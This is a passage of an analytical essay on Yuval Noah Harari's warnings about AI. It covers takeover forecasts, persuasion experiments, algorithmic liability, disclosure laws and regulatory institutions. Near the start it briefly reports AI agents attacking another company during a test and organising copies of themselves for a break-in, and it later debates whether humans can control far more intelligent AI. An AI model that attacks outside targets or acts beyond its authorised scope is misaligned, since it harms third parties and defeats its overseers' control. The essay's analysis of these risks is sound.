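Narayanan and Kapoor later narrowed their thesis to a claim about cause and effect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives individuals, organisations and governments several chances to intervene. The OpenAI incident fits this version poorly, because the agents attacked another company during a test, before any customer had deployed them. One could reply that running thousands of agents with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment. The thesis would then hold, but the public would have fewer chances to intervene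 than it seemed to imply. On their site Normal Tech, they acknowledge that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to those who hold them.

*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a similar complaint more rudely. The reviewer thinks Harari "stacks the deck in favor of AI and against human agency" by extrapolating from bad news and assuming that nobody ever takes countermeasures. Harari supposes that because some people believe QAnon, nearly everyone will fall for ideologies written by AI, but much of the evidence suggests that people are harder to persuade than that. The reviewer also notices how often Harari writes "may" and "might".

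This is a fair criticism of Harari's method, because a forecast that describes the attack in detail and leaves out the defence will always look grim. But one of the review's arguments has not held up well. The reviewer dismisses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that destroys humanity while single-mindedly making paperclips, saying that no one gives a product a single goal and releases it untested, but the agents at OpenAI did their damage during the test.

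### Will AI take over?

Harari told Swisher that a robot rebellion was unlikely "anytime soon", because AI lacked the broad intelligence to build a robot army and take over a country. He told Noema that the AIs of the time were idiots outside their narrow fields. He compared ChatGPT to an amoeba and expected the AI equivalent of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* by 2040 or 2050.

No robot army has appeared in the two years since the interview, so Harari's forecast has held. His reason, that AIs were "idiots", has held up much less well, because by late 2026 AI could prove famous conjectures and organise hundreds of copies of itself for a break-in. A robot army would still need mines, factories and a great many robots, which seems a better reason to doubt that one is imminent.

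Harari's estimates of how long humans will stay in control have varied. Fortune (2023) quoted him as giving them "five, 10, 30" more years. In an August 2026 interview with The Economist, he said that AI would take control within ten years on the present course, but insisted this was not inevitable, according to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026). El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) gave an earlier date in its headline, which said some critical thresholds might be crossed by 2028. In October, when the journalist Maria Ressa asked him how much time there was to act, he gave the answer that is easiest to defend, that nobody had any idea.

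Harari's ten-year forecast doesn't contradict what he told Swisher, because it doesn't involve robots. A Russian translation of part of the Economist interview, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), gives his reasoning about finance. Harari argues that few people understand the bond market even now, while AI handles such mathematics easily. People will therefore hand it more financial decisions, and it will devise instruments too complicated for any human to follow. People would then be in the position of cows today, with their lives governed by cheques and shares they cannot understand. This argument has the same weakness as the one about the AI bureaucrat, since regulators could forbid banks to trade what nobody can explain, although the financial crisis of 2008 is not an encouraging precedent.

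When Swisher asked for his worst case, Harari described highly intelligent machines that feel nothing taking over the planet and then spreading through the galaxy. He said this would leave the universe completely dark, without love, hate, pain or pleasure. He thought the probability was not very high but gave no number. For this to happen, AI would have to take control, conscious life would have to die out under it, and the machines would have to remain unconscious for good. Harari said only that they are non-conscious "at least so far". Each condition makes the scenario less likely, but he is right that it would be worse than any ordinary dictatorship, since nobody would be left to recover from it.

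By October 2026 he was making a broader argument. "There is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one," he told Ressa in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He said that chickens don't control humans, and that he expects the gap in intelligence between AI and humans to be at least as wide as the one between humans and chickens.

Taken literally, this is false. Some parasitic fungi have no brain and still steer the ants they infect. The cleverest person in a group is often not in charge. Harari himself told Noema that experts in nuclear physics usually take orders from experts in ideology or theology.

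Harari could answer that a physicist and a theologian are nearly equal in intelligence compared with a human and a chicken, and that a fungus relies on a single trick that evolved over millions of years. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave him with the narrower claim that nobody has ever deliberately controlled something far more intelligent than themselves. Chickens also never designed humans, tested them or decided what they could access. People can do all of this with AI, at least for now, and Harari agrees that they are still in control. The lack of a precedent doesn't prove that controlling a far more intelligent system is impossible, but it is a good reason not to build one before somebody has shown how to control it.

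## What did Harari ask governments to do to protect democracy?

Harari asked governments to make companies liable for what their algorithms promote and to ban AI systems that pose as people. He also wanted humans to supervise the algorithms that steer public debate, and new institutions to monitor AI as it changes.

### Trust and terror

Harari said on the podcast On with Kara Swisher that democracies work on trust, especially trust in institutions, while dictatorships work on terror. He argued that a would-be dictator therefore only needs people to believe nothing, rather than any particular theory, because once nobody trusts the newspapers, the courts or each other, only a dictatorship can still function. He said the Nazis and the Soviets spread general distrust as well as their own propaganda.

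Harari blames this damage on the belief that power is the only reality, which he says the far right and the Marxist left share. When a judge or scientist makes a statement, people who hold this belief ask only whose privileges it serves, not whether it is true.

This is a little unfair to Marx, who thought his account of capitalism was true as well as useful. Asking who benefits is often sensible. Judges step aside when they have a stake in a case, and journals ask authors who funded their work, so Harari's own self-correcting mechanisms depend partly on suspicion. Suspicion becomes corrosive when no evidence could answer it, as when someone believes every court is a conspiracy whatever it decides.

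"Terror" doesn't describe every dictatorship either. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many modern autocrats jail and kill fewer people than their predecessors, and stay in power by managing the news to look competent. Such rulers want the public to trust them and no other institution.

Harari blames technology for the loss of trust. Two days after the Swisher interview, at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, he said that Americans, Israelis, the French and Brazilians could no longer hold a reasoned conversation, so the cause couldn't be conditions in any one country. The pattern is less uniform than he suggests. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared 12 rich democracies over four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2022). Hostility between supporters of rival parties had grown fastest in the United States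 but fallen in Germany, Sweden and Britain, where people use the same platforms.

### Can AI talk voters round?

Harari expects AI to do more harm than social media feeds did. He asked the Commonwealth Club audience to picture democracy as a circle of people talking, and then to imagine a group of loud, persuasive and emotional robots joining it.

AI can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked British participants to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three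 times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds persuaded them about equally well. These findings directly support Harari's worry that truth gets lost when there is too much information.

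However, when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The other large experiment looks much more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) followed 3,160 people for eight weeks. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

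These results are compatible because a chatbot can change the mind of someone who argues about politics with it, but few people do so unless a researcher is paying them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for this persuasive power outside the laboratory and found no evidence of it.

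Harari argues that a would-be dictator needs to confuse people more than persuade them, so a finding that AI persuades people only in the laboratory would not fully answer him. Both experiments tested whether AI could change people's opinions on policies, not whether it could affect their trust in courts, newspapers or each other.

### The Silicon Curtain and data colonies

Harari described two international dangers to Swisher. The first is a "Silicon Curtain", a division of the world into separate information spheres whose inhabitants no longer share a reality. He now prefers the metaphor of the cocoon to that of the web, which once stood for connection. Steven Poole replied in his Guardian review that this is a matter of geopolitics. He has a point, since governments, not algorithms, decided on China's internet controls and America's limits on chip exports. But software makes such a border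 much easier to enforce.

The second danger is data colonialism. The few countries that industrialised first conquered many of the others. Harari thinks the leaders in AI could do the same without sending soldiers, if they held the data of every journalist, politician and officer in a country and also controlled what its citizens see.

The United States acted on this fear in 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. Still, Harari is too quick to assume that controlling people's attention means controlling the people, given how little eight weeks of covert argument achieved. Dependence seems the more solid worry, because a country that runs its hospitals and banks on foreign AI has to care what the supplier wants.

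### Liability for algorithms

Harari's liability proposal would not restrict users' speech. He told Swisher that he tends to agree with Zuckerberg and Musk about being very careful before silencing anyone. He holds users responsible for any hateful conspiracy theories they post, but if a platform's algorithm then recommends or automatically plays one, he wants the company held responsible for that, as makers of cars and medicines are for their products.

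In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. Courts long applied it to recommendations too, because choosing what to show is a large part of publishing.

A federal appeals court in Philadelphia broke with this five weeks before the interview. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to the girl. The judges held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so a law about other people's speech did not protect the company. An appeals court in Richmond reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 in *M.P. v. Meta*, a case brought by the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

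Platforms have had more legal setbacks in 2026, mainly over claims of addiction. On 10 August another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let about 2,400 such lawsuits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 bars them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. Meta is also trying to overturn a Los Angeles verdict against it and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argues that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms.

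Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) takes the opposing view. Every feed has to show something first, and a company that can be sued over the order may bury anything controversial. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt about the Ninth Circuit's decision, adds that the law's real value lay in ending bad cases early. The judges treated it as a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued, so a small site could win its case and still be bankrupted by the legal costs.

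Harari's concern is also harder to address through lawsuits, because nobody in particular can sue over a nation's lost trust the way a person with a broken leg can sue a carmaker. And much hateful or false political speech is legal in the United States, so it is unclear what wrong a company commits by promoting it. The lawsuits may make platforms safer for teenagers without doing much for public debate.

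### Counterfeit humans

At the Commonwealth Club, Harari compared fake humans to fake money. States have punished counterfeiters for thousands of years because finance would collapse otherwise, and he thinks trust between people needs the same protection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this comparison in The Atlantic in 2023 and called for harsh penalties for making "counterfeit people". Harari would still welcome an AI doctor if it identifies itself as an AI. He also wants users to know whether humans or bots are making a story popular.

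This proposal has come closest to becoming law. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the European Commission (2026) confirmed when it published guidelines that July. Providers must design chatbots to tell people they are dealing with an AI, though the law firm Sidley notes an exception where this is already obvious. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) adds that companies must label deepfakes, and that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

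American rules vary by state. Since 2019, five years before Harari's interview, California has banned undisclosed bots that try to sell something or sway a vote. A newer California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user might mistake it for a person.

A label may not protect people from being persuaded, though. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive bot in the week before Article 50 took effect. The bot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. When the researchers also disclosed that the bot was trying to persuade people and showed its instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

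At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, whether or not it was labelled, so the experiment provides little evidence about bots that pass for human. It does suggest that governments should require disclosure of a bot's purpose as well as the fact that it is an AI.

Enforcement is harder, because the people with the most reason to build counterfeit humans are the least likely to label them. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions state-linked groups that use AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. A platform could require every user to prove they are human, but dissidents and whistleblowers would then lose much of their anonymity.

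### Who would supervise the feed?

Harari proposed banning unsupervised algorithms from curating public debate, and he replied "absolutely" when Swisher read the proposal out. He trusts human curators more because we have thousands of years of experience with humans and none with AI.

Human editors could not do this job item by item. YouTube has said that users upload about 500 hours of video every minute. Watching all of it once would take some 30,000 people at any moment, or more than 120,000 full-time workers, and someone would still have to decide what to show to whom. At this scale, people have to supervise the rules that the algorithm follows. Australian Book Review quotes *Nexus* as calling for institutions that "combine the powers of humans and computers" to check that algorithms are safe and fair.

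The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires something similar. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess whether their systems endanger elections or civic debate, pay for independent audits, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. An audit can become a formality, and a company can pass one while still ranking posts by engagement.

Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, who shared the Commonwealth Club stage with Harari, proposed a more concrete rule: after two people had passed a post on, it would lose its share button, though users could still copy and paste it. The rule is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. Raskin said Facebook's leaked documents showed that this would reduce misinformation and hate speech more than the billions the company spent on moderation, but that Facebook declined because engagement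 would drop a little.

Most other kinds of supervision do require somebody to decide, and a government with that power over the feed has what a would-be dictator wants. This seems the best reason to regulate how posts spread rather than what they contain. California's SB 976, one such rule for children, requires parental consent for personalised feeds and sets a default limit of an hour a day. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block it. Masnick attacked the decision for protecting a platform's right to remove speech but not its right to recommend it.

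### Living institutions

Harari doubts that any fixed law can keep up with AI agents that change after legislators have written it. He wants "living institutions", staffed by some of the world's best people and with enough money to understand AI and react as it develops. Regulation would come later. "Before teeth, we need eyes so we know what to bite," he said at the Commonwealth Club. He wants at least one of them to be international, because countries such as Colombia, Egypt and Bangladesh otherwise depend on what American and Chinese companies and governments choose to tell them.

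He also thinks countries would agree on such a body more easily than on a ban on killer robots, because a country can hide a weapons laboratory, but everyone can check whether it has paid its contribution.

Parts of what Harari asked for now exist. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. The panel summarises evidence for all member states, but it covers only non-military AI and cannot force companies to give it access. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, has more than 100 expert contributors. It also reviews existing research rather than testing models.

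National AI institutes come closer to letting governments examine AI for themselves. Britain's started with £100 million in 2023, tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and has run dozens of studies of AI's influence on people, with over 80,000 participants. The American institute had far less money, about $10 million according to the Commonwealth Club's moderator, at a time when OpenAI had just raised $6.5 billion. Harari answered that nobody could understand companies worth hundreds of billions on that budget, partly because talented people want to work with the newest technology as well as earn high salaries.

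International bodies therefore lack access, while a few national ones have access that companies grant voluntarily. Harari's idea of starting with observation also has a drawback, because an institution that can only observe may document a disaster well but be unable to prevent it.

### Slowing down

In March 2023 Harari signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. At the Commonwealth Club he called the letter "a PR trick" and said nobody had really expected everyone to stop. Raskin thought it had worked as publicity, because people began talking about the risks only afterwards.

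Two days before the interview, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing and a shutdown mechanism for the largest AI models. Swisher called the bill problematic and rather unspecific, and mentioned Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's warning that it would hurt smaller developers.

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but it has no shutdown requirement. The law is closer to Harari's "eyes" than to his "teeth", and it probably suits his theory of regulation better than the vetoed bill did.

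Some AI executives say their rivals keep them from slowing down. Harari replies that these executives distrust other humans yet expect to be able to trust the AI they are building. He told the Commonwealth Club that clever people were working on the wrong problem and should first work out how humans can trust each other.

The reply exposes an inconsistency but doesn't remove the dilemma, because an executive could admit to having no idea whether the AI will be trustworthy and still prefer to build it before a rival does. A binding agreement would help, but Harari's point about secret weapons laboratories also applies here. The best hope is that training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than a drone workshop.

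By October 2026 Harari had a narrower request. When Maria Ressa asked him in London whether AI development should stop or pause, he said he advocated neither, according to The Nerve. He wants people to use existing AI in medicine and transport and to give up the race to superintelligence, which he called "ideological, almost religious". This is easier to defend than a general pause because it gives up fewer benefits. But someone would have to decide where useful AI ends and the race begins, and that line is hard to draw because even a laboratory looking for a cancer drug will always want a slightly better model.
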